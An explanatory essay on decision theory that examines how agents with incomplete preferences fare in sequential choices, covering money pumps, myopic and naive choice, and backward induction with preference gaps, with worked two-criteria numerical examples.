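# Myopic and sophisticated choice for agents with incomplete preferences

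## Preference gaps and choices made in sequence

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Its standard form, expected utility theory, assumes that for any two prospects (outcomes or probability distributions over outcomes), the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Many people's preferences seem to be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of prospects they neither prefer one nor are indifferent. For example, someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician may prefer neither career and still deny that the two are equally good.

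Incompleteness does little harm in a single choice, since the agent can take either option without going against its preferences. Over several choices, however, the agent can end up with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have had, even if each choice was acceptable on its own. An agent might try to avoid this by predicting its later choices and working back from them, but it has little basis for prediction when its preferences don't settle what it will choose later. Similar problems arise for agents with imprecise beliefs rather than incomplete preferences.

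### Gaps, indifference and small improvements

Decision theorists usually define preference and indifference using a single relation, "at least as preferred as". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent prefers X to Y when it finds X at least as preferable as Y but does not find Y at least as preferable as X. It is indifferent when it finds each at least as preferable as the other. It has a preference gap when it finds neither at least as preferable as the other. Completeness, a standard axiom of expected utility theory, rules out preference gaps.

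Some economists would say that preference gaps cannot exist. If "prefers X to Y" only means "is disposed to choose X over Y", then Completeness holds automatically, because the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and on that view an agent can choose without having ranked the options. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a preference more exactly as a disposition to arrive at a certain mental ranking if one were to compare the two prospects. On this definition, an agent who hasn't compared two prospects doesn't necessarily have a gap between them. There is a gap only if the agent, on comparing them, would rank neither at least as high as the other.

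An agent with a preference gap between two options can look the same as an agent that is indifferent between them, since either agent might pick either option. The usual way to tell them apart is the small-improvement test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives the example of Kay, for whom a six-day beach holiday with her children is neither better nor worse than a two-month course in oil painting. A seven-day holiday would be slightly better than a six-day one, so if the six-day holiday and the course were equally good, the seven-day holiday would be better than the course. Kay does not find it better, so she has a preference gap between the six-day holiday and the course rather than being indifferent.

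The test also works with sourings instead of sweetenings. A souring of a prospect differs from it only in being slightly worse in one respect the agent cares about, and a sweetening differs only in being slightly better in one such respect. If an agent is indifferent between two prospects, any souring of one makes the agent prefer the other. A preference gap survives at least some sourings. Gustafsson stipulates this by treating a pair of prospects as a case of indifference if every souring would create a preference. Without some such difference, the distinction between gaps and indifference would have no practical content, because an agent that satisfies expected utility theory would be no easier to exploit if all its indifferences were relabelled as gaps. He also makes the substantive assumption that if a rational gap survives a souring of one prospect, it survives some souring of the other.

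Gustafsson (2013) argued that the small-improvement argument fails to reveal a preference gap, since some of the comparisons it relies on might be indeterminate. For example, it may be unsettled whether the seven-day holiday is better than the course. This objection matters less for problems of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often treat two alternatives as neither better nor worse nor equal because weighing them would be too taxing, and anyone who chooses on that basis can run into the same difficulties.

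Writers on value call some options "incommensurable" or "incomparable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports no clear consensus on what "incomparable" means, since Joseph Raz uses the two words interchangeably and Ruth Chang uses them for distinct concepts. A preference gap is a fact about an agent's preferences, regardless of how the options compare in value.

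### An example with two criteria

Suppose an agent scores its options on two criteria. For Kay these might be time with her children and progress at painting. Option A scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second, written (10, 0), and option B scores (0, 10). To compare them the agent needs a weight w for the first criterion, which leaves 1 − w for the second, so that an option (a, b) has the overall score

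wa + (1 − w)b.

The agent accepts any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and it prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher overall score at every weight in that range. Four more options are A+ = (11, 0), a sweetening of A; A− = (9, 0), a souring of A; A−− = (8, 0), A soured twice; and B− = (0, 9), a souring of B.

| Option | Scores | Overall at w = 0.4 | Overall at w = 0.5 | Overall at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
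| A+ | (11, 0) | 4.4 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| A | (10, 0) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| A− | (9, 0) | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| A−− | (8, 0) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| B | (0, 10) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| B− | (0, 9) | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The agent prefers A+ to A, A to A−, and A− to A−−, because the A-type option with the higher first score wins at every weight. It likewise prefers B to B−. There is a preference gap between every A-type option and every B-type option, because neither wins at every weight. At w = 0.4, the best A-type option scores 4.4 and the worst B-type option scores 5.4, so every B-type option wins. At w = 0.6, the worst A-type option scores 4.8 and the best B-type option scores 4.0, so every A-type option wins.

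By contrast, an agent whose weight is fixed at 0.5 gives A and B 5 points each and is indifferent between them. Removing one point from A makes this agent prefer B, and adding one makes it prefer A+ to B. Changes of that size don't give the agent with the range of weights a preference, but larger changes can. That agent would prefer B to an option (6, 0), which would score at most 3.6, below B's lowest score of 4. It would prefer an option (16, 0) to B, because that option would score at least 6.4, above B's highest score of 6.

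A common way to represent incomplete preferences is with a set of utility functions instead of a single one. The example is a small case of this, in which each weight gives one function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists require that incomplete preferences can be completed without breaking any other requirement of rationality, such as transitivity. The example meets this condition because fixing w at any value in the range completes the preferences in this way.

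Preference gaps are not transitive, unlike indifference, and this will matter most in what follows. An agent that is indifferent between A and B, and between B and A−, ought to be indifferent between A and A−. But an agent can have a gap between A and B, and another between B and A−, and still prefer A to A−.

A choice rule determines which options such an agent may choose. An option is permissible if the agent's preferences and choice rule do not forbid it. Under maximality, the simplest rule, an option is permissible if the agent prefers no available option to it. Offered A, A− and B together, the agent may choose A or B but not A−, because it prefers A to A−. Offered only A− and B, it may choose either. A series of choices can therefore make A− permissible by removing A from the available options.

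### Decision trees

A decision tree shows a series of choices in the order the agent will face them. Squares mark where the agent chooses, and circles mark where chance decides. The branches from a square are the agent's options, and each path ends in an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. At the first square, he can have himself tied to the mast or sail unconstrained. Being tied to the mast gets him home to Ithaca with some humiliation, while sailing unconstrained brings him to a second square, where he can stay with the sirens or sail on. Ulysses has complete preferences, but they will change when he hears the song. In the trees that follow, the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, and any problems come from gaps in those preferences.

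A plan specifies what to choose at every choice point the agent can reach while following it. Two decision trees, each with two choice points and three plans, recur in the literature.

| Plan | Souring tree: keep A, or go on to a choice between A− and B | Sweetening tree: keep A, or go on to a choice between A+ and B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first choice | A | A (dominated by A+) |
| Go on, then take the A-type option | A− (dominated by A) | A+ |
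| Go on, then take B | B | B |

An outcome is dominated if the agent prefers another outcome that it could have secured by a different sequence of choices. In the souring tree, A− is dominated, and the agent reaches it by two steps that both look harmless. At the first choice, continuing can lead to B, and the agent does not prefer A to B. At the second choice, it does not prefer B to A−.

John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has this structure. God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Suppose Abraham cannot weigh obeying God against saving Isaac. Then he may reasonably set out, and at the foot of the mountain he may just as reasonably turn back. But turning back there is definitely worse than never setting out, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. Staying at home is A,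 turning back is A−, and the sacrifice is B.

In the sweetening tree, the agent may stop too early and end up with A, which is dominated because the agent could have gone on and taken A+. The tree comes from a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. John Wentworth had once described an agent that will not trade an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, and had seen nothing wrong with it. Wentworth took this back in *Why Not Subagents?* and claimed that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment on the post that the result depends on a myopic rule for accepting trades.

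Whether the second step in the souring tree is harmless depends on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Under this principle, what is rational at a choice point depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. Once the agent has gone on, A is out of reach, so its earlier availability is irrelevant, and the agent should treat A− and B as if they had been the only options all along. In *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees*, Troffaes (2012) studies a closely related principle for choice rules that allow incomparable options, namely that the best solution of a tree should not depend on any larger tree that contains it.

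An agent could get around the principle by redescribing the outcomes. It could say that it cares about the difference between "A−" and "A− when I could have kept A", and refuse only the second. Gustafsson replies that if there were no limit on such descriptions, any sequence of choices would count as rational. He therefore treats two outcomes as distinct only if an agent may rationally care which one it gets, and he denies that an agent may rationally care about a lost opportunity for its own sake. Those who think past commitments can matter in their own right will disagree.

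### Money pumps

The souring tree is also a series of trades. The agent holds A, and someone offers it B in exchange for A, then A− in exchange for B. An agent that accepts both trades ends up with A−, which is worse than the A it could have kept. This is a money pump, and philosophers use money pumps to argue that the preferences that lead an agent into one are irrational.

The argument has force only if the agent knows the whole tree before it starts, since losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. The best-known money pump, which targets cyclic preferences, shows how much depends on this knowledge. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and holds X. It is offered Z in exchange for X, then Y for Z, and then X−, a worse version of X, for Y. If X− is only slightly worse than X, the agent will prefer it to Y. An agent that does not foresee the later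 offers therefore accepts all three and ends up with X− instead of X. An agent that knows the tree can see that it would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means exchanging Z for X−. It presumably prefers Z, so it refuses the second offer and keeps Z without a loss.

This agent can be exploited too if the offers are rearranged. Suppose the first offer is X− for X, the second is Y for X and the third is Z for X, and the series ends as soon as the agent accepts one. The agent would accept the third offer, so refusing the second means getting Z. It prefers Y to Z, so it would accept the second offer, and refusing the first therefore means getting Y. It prefers X− to Y, so it accepts X− at the first offer, although it could have kept X by refusing all three.

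This is a forcing money pump because rationality requires the agent to take each step towards paying for what it could have kept for free. In a non-forcing money pump, rationality only permits those steps. The souring tree is non-forcing, since nothing requires the agent to take A− at the second choice. Gustafsson points out that this makes it a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up having only given the agent B in exchange for A, which need not benefit the exploiter or hurt the agent.

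The sweetening tree is not a money pump in Gustafsson's sense, because an agent that stops at A has paid nothing and has only passed up a free improvement. Gustafsson does not take that alone as a sign of irrationality, arguing that in some infinite series of offers even an agent with impeccable preferences must forgo a sure gain. It is not obvious that this argument carries over to a tree with two choices, where the agent could have had A+ by going on and taking it.

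### Four ways to go through a tree

How an agent fares in these decision trees depends on how it connects one choice with the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "naive" and "myopic" for the same approach, but Gustafsson distinguishes them, and the distinction is worth keeping when preferences have gaps.

- A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make.
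- A naive chooser looks over all the plans, picks one with an acceptable outcome and starts on it, without asking whether it will later follow it.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will choose later and treats those predictions as fixing what each present option leads to.
- A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it because it adopted it, even where it would otherwise have chosen differently.

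## Choosers who do not predict their later choices

Myopic and naive choosers both act without predicting their later choices, but a naive chooser considers more of the decision tree. When a myopic chooser gets an offer, it compares only what it holds now with what it would hold after accepting. A naive chooser compares the outcomes of all the plans still open to it. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson takes the concept of myopic choice from Dow (1984) and McClennen (1990), and the concept of naive choice from Pollak (1968) and Hammond (1976).

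Some authors treat the two as one, which does no harm in the souring tree because both can reach the same outcomes there. In other trees, the outcomes they can reach differ.

### The myopic chooser and the fair coin

If we treat the souring tree as a series of trades, the myopic chooser compares A with B at the first offer and B with A− at the second. It finds a gap both times, so under maximality it may accept or refuse each trade. It never compares A− with A, the only two outcomes in the tree between which it has a preference.

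Gustafsson reports an example from Wlodek Rabinowicz in which the agent is undecided between two complete rankings. One puts B above A and A above A−, and the other puts A above A− and A− above B. Trading A for B is an improvement on the first ranking, and trading B for A− is an improvement on the second, but both rankings put A above A−. The example with two criteria works in the same way. With a weight of 0.4, trading A for B raises the overall score from 4 to 6. With a weight of 0.6, trading B for A− raises it from 4 to 5.4. No weight in the range gives A− a higher score than A. When there are two options, maximality requires only that some weight in the range give the chosen option at least as high a score as the other, and that weight can differ from one choice to the next.

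Maximality also does not determine how likely each choice is. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin whenever it has a gap. With probability 1/2 it refuses the first trade and keeps A. Otherwise it tosses again and ends up with either B or A−, each with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

These figures depend on the coin's bias. An agent that accepts each permissible trade with probability p ends up with A− with probability p². An agent with the same preferences that accepts every permissible trade is certain to end up with A−, and one that accepts none is certain to keep A.

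### Why planning does not protect the naive chooser

The naive chooser considers every plan in the souring tree before it moves. It prefers A to A−, so it rejects the plan that ends in A− and may pick either the plan for A or the plan for B. Suppose it picks the plan for B and accepts the first trade. At the second choice it considers its plans again, and only A− and B remain. It has a gap between them, so it may now take A−, the one outcome it rejected at the start. Abraham is a naive chooser of this kind if he sets out intending to sacrifice Isaac and then turns back at the foot of the mountain.

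Neither the agent's preferences nor A− has changed. The agent rejected A− because A was available, but its own first step removed A. Having B as its goal does not stop it from choosing A−, because it never preferred B to A−.

An agent with complete and transitive preferences would not have this problem. Suppose it is indifferent between A and B, prefers A to A−, and sets out for B. By transitivity it also prefers B to A−, so it still has a reason to reject A− once A is out of reach. The same holds for any such agent in a decision tree without chance. The outcome it picks at the start is at least as preferable to it as every alternative, so it prefers that outcome to anything worse than one of the alternatives. An agent with a gap between A and B may choose B even though it does not prefer B to A−, so it can lose its reason for rejecting A− while following an acceptable plan.

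If the naive chooser tosses a fair coin between its acceptable plans, and tosses again at the second choice, its probabilities are 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and A−, the same as the myopic chooser's.

### Where the two choosers differ

The myopic and naive choosers can behave differently in the sweetening tree, where an agent holding A is offered B for A and then A+ for B. The myopic chooser compares A only with B, so it may refuse the first trade and miss A+. If it decides by flipping a fair coin, this happens half the time. The naive chooser sees that it could get A+, which makes keeping A unacceptable, so it accepts the first trade. It ends up with A+ or B, neither of which is dominated.

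In another series the naive chooser can do worse. Suppose the first offer is A− for A and the second is B for A−. The possible outcomes are the same as in the souring tree, since the agent either keeps A or goes on to choose between A− and B. The only difference is that the agent holds A− instead of B between the two choices. The myopic chooser prefers A to A−, so it refuses the first trade and keeps A. The naive chooser may accept that trade as a step towards B. Because it has a gap between A− and B, it may then refuse the second trade and end up with A− when it could have kept A.

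A myopic chooser's choice depends partly on what it would hold before reaching a final outcome, so a decision tree that shows only the final outcomes does not determine what it will do. A naive chooser's choice depends only on the outcomes it can still reach.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* describes a tree in which neither chooser has a safe first step. The agent first chooses between A and B. It may then keep its choice or swap it for a worse version of the option it rejected, trading A for B− or B for A−. An agent that swaps always ends up with something worse than the option it first rejected, while an agent that keeps its first choice does not.

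The table below gives the probability of a dominated outcome in each series if the agent flips a fair coin to settle every gap, whether between trades or between plans.

| Series of offers | Myopic chooser | Naive chooser |
|---|---|---|
| B for A, then A− for B | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B for A, then A+ for B | 1/2 | 0 |
| A− for A, then B for A− | 0 | 1/4 |
| A or B, then a soured version of the rejected option | 1/2 | 1/2 |

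### Comparison with cyclic preferences

The agent with cyclic preferences described earlier prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and it trades X for Z, Z for Y and Y for X−. In a story that Gustafsson adapts from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, X, Y and Z are full, associate and assistant professorships, each less prestigious but better paid than the one before. A dean charges the candidate $20 for each exchange, so the candidate ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

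A myopic chooser with these preferences has to accept every trade, because each one gives it something it prefers to what it holds, even after the payment. It loses money with probability 1. In the souring tree, by contrast, it could refuse either trade without going against any preference.

For naive choosers the contrast is less sharp. When only the last trade costs anything, maximality can't guide choice in the cyclic case, because for each option there is another that the agent prefers. Gustafsson instead uses the uncovered-choice rule, which forbids an option only if the agent prefers some other available option both to that option and to everything it likes less than that option. In the souring tree this rule agrees with maximality and forbids only A−. In the cyclic case it forbids X− at the start, provided the agent also prefers Z to X−, because the agent prefers X both to X− and to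 Y, the only option it likes less than X−.

That leaves X, Y and Z. The naive chooser may refuse the first trade and keep X, so the first step towards a loss is optional for it as well. But it may also plan to get Y and accept the first two trades. At the third offer it must then exchange Y for X−, because it prefers X−. So it can never carry out a plan to get Y, whereas a naive chooser with a gap may plan to get B and succeed.

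With cyclic preferences, every outcome is dominated, because the agent prefers Z to X, Y to Z, and X to both Y and X−. The agent therefore cannot avoid a dominated outcome, and Gustafsson objects more specifically that it knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. In the souring tree, by contrast, A and B are both undominated, and the agent can reach either without going against its preferences.

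### Required steps, permitted steps and the charge of irrationality

A money-pump argument needs a principle that connects the agent's loss to a fault in its preferences. Gustafsson proposes that preferences are irrational if having them would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. The idea is that an agent's rationality should not depend on which situations it happens to meet. On this view, it doesn't matter if no dean will ever offer anyone such a series of contracts.

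The principle applies only where the preferences force the violation. Cyclic preferences force a myopic chooser to commit it, but preference gaps in the souring tree do not. Two agents with the same gaps can face the same offers, and one can get A− while the other gets B. Something other than their preferences has to explain the difference, such as a coin toss or a habit of accepting trades.

Because each step is optional, an agent can also add a rule that blocks the loss without ever choosing against a preference. Refusing every trade that is not an improvement would block the loss here, but the same rule would keep the agent from getting A+ in the sweetening tree. A myopic chooser with cyclic preferences can't avoid the loss this way, because any rule that blocked it would forbid a trade the agent prefers to make. Gustafsson acknowledges that further requirements may block non-forcing money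 pumps.

He is also cautious about calling the steps "permitted". In his view, an agent with a gap between two options has no positive permission to choose either, although neither choice is irrational. He adds that this doesn't affect the argument, which requires only that neither choice is irrational.

All this weakens the charge against preference gaps without fully answering it. An agent relies on its preferences and choice rule for guidance, and in the souring tree these give it no reason to avoid either step towards an outcome it disprefers to what it started with. But the fault could lie in maximality, or in choosing myopically or naively, rather than in the gaps.

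### Would a fully informed agent look ahead?

One objection is that the myopic chooser is not a serious model of a rational agent. The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that such an agent implicitly believes its current choice is its last. The post recommends looking at the full tree, picking an outcome that does not involve being pumped, and sticking to a plan that reaches it. Gustafsson makes a related criticism of Peterson (2007), who argued that accepting the first trade in the souring tree must be permissible. Gustafsson replies that this argument assumes myopic reasoning and that foresight can block it.

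The objection succeeds against the myopic chooser, at least when the agent knows which offers are coming. But the naive chooser can still end up with A−, even though it also looks at the full tree and picks an acceptable outcome. The LessWrong proposal avoids this only because its last part has the agent stick to its plan, which makes it a resolute chooser. An agent could instead predict its second choice and take that into account at the first, which neither the myopic nor the naive chooser does.

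An agent cannot plan for later offers that it does not expect. If it takes every offer to be the last, it will choose as the myopic chooser does, however good it is at planning or prediction. Its loss might show only that it lacked information.

The charge against cyclic preferences still holds if agents look ahead, because other series of offers can exploit agents that use backward induction, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz note in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. So the standard cyclic pump is a simple illustration of a problem that doesn't depend on short-sightedness. The way myopic and naive choosers go through the souring tree doesn't show that preference gaps create such a problem.

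### Does a merely possible loss show a defect?

Another objection is that the agent in the souring tree only risks a loss, and taking risks can be reasonable. The example with two criteria gives this some support. If the agent scores a lottery by its average on each criterion, then settling both gaps by a fair coin is worth (7.25, 2.5), while keeping A is worth (10, 0). With a weight of 0.4 on the first criterion, tossing the coin scores higher, by 4.4 to 4.0. With a weight of 0.6, keeping A scores higher, by 6.0 to 5.35. The agent therefore has a gap between keeping A for certain and leaving both choices to the coin.

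But the agent could have had the same chance of B with no risk of A−. If it accepts the first trade with probability 1/4 and then always keeps B, it ends up with A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, which is worth (7.5, 2.5). It prefers this to the coin tosses at every weight, because the coin tosses score a quarter of a point lower on the first criterion and the same on the second. The risk of A− therefore comes entirely from leaving the second choice open.

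This criticism is about how the agent chooses, and it would apply to any agent that took a pointless risk. It does not show that the preferences are at fault, since an agent with those preferences could have avoided the risk. The size of the probability matters to someone who worries about what an agent will lose in practice because of preference gaps, but much less to Gustafsson, who says his arguments are not meant to show that the preferences they target are likely to have bad effects.

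### Can a sequence be irrational when no step is?

A defender of preference gaps might accept that trading A for B and then B for A− is irrational as a sequence, but deny that either trade is irrational in itself. The Prisoner's Dilemma seems to provide a precedent, since each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both get less if both defect than if both cooperate. Hedden, as Gustafsson reports, uses this comparison to defend agents whose choices over time add up to a bad result. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma depends on the players having different preferences, whereas the agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout. The agent also knows at each choice what it chose before, so it should have no trouble coordinating with itself.

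The reply is more convincing for cyclic preferences than for gaps. An agent with a gap can act on the same preferences at both choices and still take A− after giving up A, because those preferences don't determine which option to take. Knowing that it gave up A would help at the second choice only if the agent counted that fact against A−, which decision-tree separability rules out.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* argues that the defender should go further and stop calling the sequence irrational at all. It considers three principles, each of which looks plausible:

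- Where no risk is involved, it is less rational to perform a sequence of choices whose outcome one knows to be worse than that of another available sequence than to perform one without this flaw.
- One sequence can be more rational than another only if some of the individual choices in it are more rational.
- Where only the value of the options matters, one option can be more rational than another only if some comparison between the options now available favours it.

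These principles conflict. Suppose an agent turns down A+ in favour of B, and can then keep B or swap it for A. Swapping would leave it with A, which is worse than the A+ it turned down, so the principles about sequences imply that B is the more rational choice at the second step. Now suppose it turns down B+ in favour of A, and can then keep A or swap it for B. By the same reasoning, A is the more rational choice. But both second steps are choices between A and B, and no comparison between A and B can favour each of them over the other.

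The paper gives up the principle about worse outcomes and concludes that an agent can pump itself without being less rational for it. It argues that giving up the principle about available options would mean committing the sunk cost fallacy, because options the agent has already lost would count for or against those that remain. If a sequence of choices could be less rational than the choices in it, judging the sequence irrational might have no bearing on what the agent should do at any step.

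This conclusion implies that an agent who knows exactly which offers are coming and trades A for B and then B for A− is no less rational than one who keeps A. Gustafsson rejects this because he thinks it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. He also holds that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice unless the agent's preferences or credences are irrational. Calling the preferences irrational at this stage would assume what the money pump was supposed to prove, and separability implies that choosing A− at the second step is rationally permissible. He therefore concludes that the irrational choice is the first trade, which the agent makes knowing that it may later choose A−.

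## Backward induction when a later choice is left open

To judge the first trade properly, an agent in the souring tree needs some idea of what it will do at the second. Backward induction is the standard way to use such predictions. It gives clear answers when the agent has a preference at every later choice, but it needs an extra rule when a preference gap leaves a later choice open.

### The procedure with complete preferences

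Backward induction has three steps:

1. Go to the last choices in the tree, those with no further choice after them, and find the option the agent prefers at each.
2. Replace each of these choices with the outcome of the preferred option, as if nothing else could happen there.
3. Treat the choices just before them as the new last choices, and repeat until only the first choice remains.

The first step relies on decision-tree separability, because the agent predicts each choice from its preferences between the options that would still be open.

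This is how foresight stops the standard pump against cyclic preferences. In that pump, the agent holds X and prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and the exploiter offers it Z, then Y, then X−. The agent predicts that it would refuse the second offer, because accepting would lead to X−, so the first offer is really a choice between Z and X. It accepts, keeps Z and pays nothing.

The procedure works here even though the preferences are cyclic, because each choice has only two options and the agent prefers one to the other. A choice among X, Y and Z might leave the agent with no acceptable option. Rabinowicz calls this case a vicious cycle in *Money Pump with Foresight*.

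### Trust after a mistake

In 1997 Rabinowicz found a money pump that works against an agent with cyclic preferences even if the agent uses backward induction. The exploiter makes the same offers as before but repeats any offer the agent refuses, stopping after three offers in total. The agent always accepts the last offer, so its first two responses determine what it gets.

| First two responses | Holding before the last offer | Last offer | Outcome |
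|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, accept | Y | X− | X− |
| Accept, refuse | Z | Y | Y |
| Refuse, accept | Z | Y | Y |
| Refuse, refuse | X | Z | Z |

If the agent accepts the first offer, its second response determines whether it ends up with X− or Y, and it prefers X−. If it refuses the first offer, its second response determines whether it ends up with Y or Z, and it prefers Y. Its first response therefore determines whether it ends up with X− or Y. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with X−, which is the X it started with minus a payment.

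This reasoning assumes that the agent would choose well even after a mistake. If backward induction is right, refusing the first offer is a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that an agent that had just made a mistake might have reason to distrust its later choices, and that mistakes might become a habit.

Gustafsson shows in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a different set of predictions is also consistent. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepts the first offer, it will wrongly refuse the next two and get Z, and that if it refuses the first offer, it will get Y. It prefers Y to Z, so it should refuse the first offer. Accepting would be a mistake, and the agent predicts bad choices only after that mistake. To exclude these predictions, backward induction must assume that a rational agent would stay rational, and would still expect to choose rationally later, even after choosing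 irrationally.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this assumption by using trees in which every move that backward induction recommends ends the problem. They call such trees BI-terminating. One of them is the pump in which the exploiter offers X−, then Y, then Z in exchange for X, and stops as soon as the agent accepts. Here it is enough to assume that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself, at choices it can reach without a mistake. The argument works by contradiction:

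- Suppose the agent could rationally refuse the first two offers. At the second offer it would expect to accept Z at the third. But it prefers Y to Z, so refusing the second offer would be a mistake.
- Suppose it could rationally refuse the first offer. By the previous step, it would then accept Y at the second. But it prefers X− to Y, so refusing the first offer would be a mistake too.

The agent must therefore accept X− at once. If each preference in the cycle still holds when the preferred option costs one cent more, a longer series of the same kind can make the agent pay more than a million dollars at the first offer.

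One might object that this agent could never have kept X, because it could not make itself refuse the later offers. Gustafsson agrees that accepting X− is rational given the agent's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they prevent the agent from keeping X.

The souring and sweetening trees don't need the stronger assumption about trust either. Each has only one later choice, which the agent reaches by going on. If going on is rational, the agent still trusts itself when it gets there. If going on is a mistake, the agent can show this by supposing that going on is rational and deriving a contradiction. So preference gaps cause difficulty in these trees for a different reason.

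### Where a gap stops the procedure

In the souring tree, backward induction fails at the first step. The agent has a preferential gap between A− and B, so both are permissible at the second choice, and there is no preferred option whose outcome could replace that choice.

Indifference doesn't cause this problem. If an agent with complete and transitive preferences is indifferent between two outcomes, both compare in the same way with every other outcome, so the agent can replace the later choice with either one. A− and B compare differently with A, since the agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between A and B.

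A simple fix is to pick one of the permissible outcomes arbitrarily and treat it as the prediction. Le Roux (2007), in *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, shows how this can go wrong with just one agent, three outcomes and one preference, in an example with the same structure as the sweetening tree. Suppose the agent predicts that it would take B at the second choice. It has a gap between A and B, so it may keep A, although it could have gone on to the second choice and taken A+ there. In the souring tree, the same fix is safe if the prediction comes true. An agent that predicts A− keeps A, and one that predicts B ends up with A or B.

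Le Roux repairs the procedure by completing the preferences before solving the tree. Three strict rankings of A+, A and B put A+ above A, with B at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. The agent goes on under all three, taking B if B is at the top and A+ otherwise. No ranking leaves it with A, and in the souring tree none leads to A−.

This repair works for any preferences without cycles. It yields a set of choices that the agent cannot improve on, by its original preferences, from any point in the tree. The completed ranking keeps all the original preferences, so dropping the added ones gives the agent no new reason to choose differently. But the agent has to solve the tree as if it ranked A against B, which it does not. To reason from its actual preferences, it has to treat the second choice as open.

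### Rules for comparing sets of outcomes

An outcome is a permissible outcome of an option if the agent could reach it by taking that option and then making only permissible choices. Keeping A has one permissible outcome, A. Going on has two: A− and B in the souring tree, and A+ and B in the sweetening tree. At the first choice, the agent must therefore compare a single outcome with a set. The following rules specify when the agent may choose an option F over an alternative G.

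- The some-continuation rule allows F if F has a permissible outcome to which the agent prefers no permissible outcome of G.
- The every-continuation rule forbids F only if the agent prefers every permissible outcome of G to every permissible outcome of F.
- The worst-case rule forbids F if the agent prefers the worst permissible outcome of G to the worst permissible outcome of F.
- The lottery rule gives probabilities to the agent's later choices and treats each option as a lottery over its permissible outcomes. It forbids F if the agent prefers the lottery for G.
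- The dominance rule forbids F if the agent prefers some permissible outcome of G to some permissible outcome of F, and finds every permissible outcome of G at least as preferable as every permissible outcome of F.
- Precaution forbids F if the agent prefers some permissible outcome of G to some permissible outcome of F, and prefers no permissible outcome of F to any permissible outcome of G.

**Some or every continuation.** In the souring tree, the some-continuation and every-continuation rules both allow the agent to go on, because it does not prefer A to B. The two rules agree whenever the alternative has only one outcome, because both then forbid an option exactly when all its continuations are worse than that outcome. They can disagree when the alternative has several outcomes, as in the sweetening tree. There, the some-continuation rule forbids keeping A because the agent prefers A+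 to A, while the every-continuation rule allows it because the agent does not prefer B to A.

The worst-case rule doesn't settle the choice in either tree, because the agent has a gap between A− and B, so neither is the worst outcome of going on, and the same is true of A+ and B. The rule is easier to apply when the outcomes are numbers. Le Roux describes a choice between an option that yields either 0 or 5 and one that yields 1, 2 or 3, with no probabilities given. The second option is better if the agent compares the lowest payoffs, and the first if it compares the highest.

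In the two-criteria example, the agent can use the weights to score each option, because at any single weight one permissible outcome has the lowest score. Suppose the agent prefers one option to another if the first option's lowest score is higher at every weight. The table gives each option's lowest and highest scores.

| Option | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
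| Go on in the souring tree: lowest | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Go on in the souring tree: highest | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Go on in the sweetening tree: lowest | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Go on in the sweetening tree: highest | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

In the souring tree, an agent that compares the lowest scores must keep A, because the lowest score for going on can't be higher than the score of A−, which is below that of A at every weight. In the sweetening tree, neither option scores higher at every weight, so this agent may keep A and miss A+. An agent that compares the highest scores must go on in the sweetening tree, but it may also go on in the souring tree and end up with A−.

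*Sequential Decision Making under Uncertain Future Preferences* studies a related model in which the agent does not yet know its later trade-off weights. The weights may be selected from a set to harm the agent, to help it or at random. These cases correspond roughly to expecting the worst continuation, expecting the best and treating the continuations as a lottery.

**Lotteries.** Under the lottery rule, whether the agent must keep A depends on the probability q that it will take B at the second choice. In the two-criteria example, if the agent scores a lottery by its average on each criterion, going on in the souring tree is worth (9(1 − q), 10q). With a weight of 0.4 on the first criterion, going on scores 3.6 + 2.4q and keeping A scores 4.0. With a weight of 0.6, the scores are 5.4 − 1.4q and 6.0. The agent must therefore keep A if q is below 1/6, and otherwise it may do either.

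In the sweetening tree, going on scores 4.4 + 1.6q with a weight of 0.4 and 6.6 − 2.6q with a weight of 0.6. The agent must go on if q is below 3/13, and otherwise it may go on or not. If it would settle the second choice with a fair coin, it may go on or not in both trees. This analysis assumes that an agent can assign probabilities to its own open choices, which is disputed.

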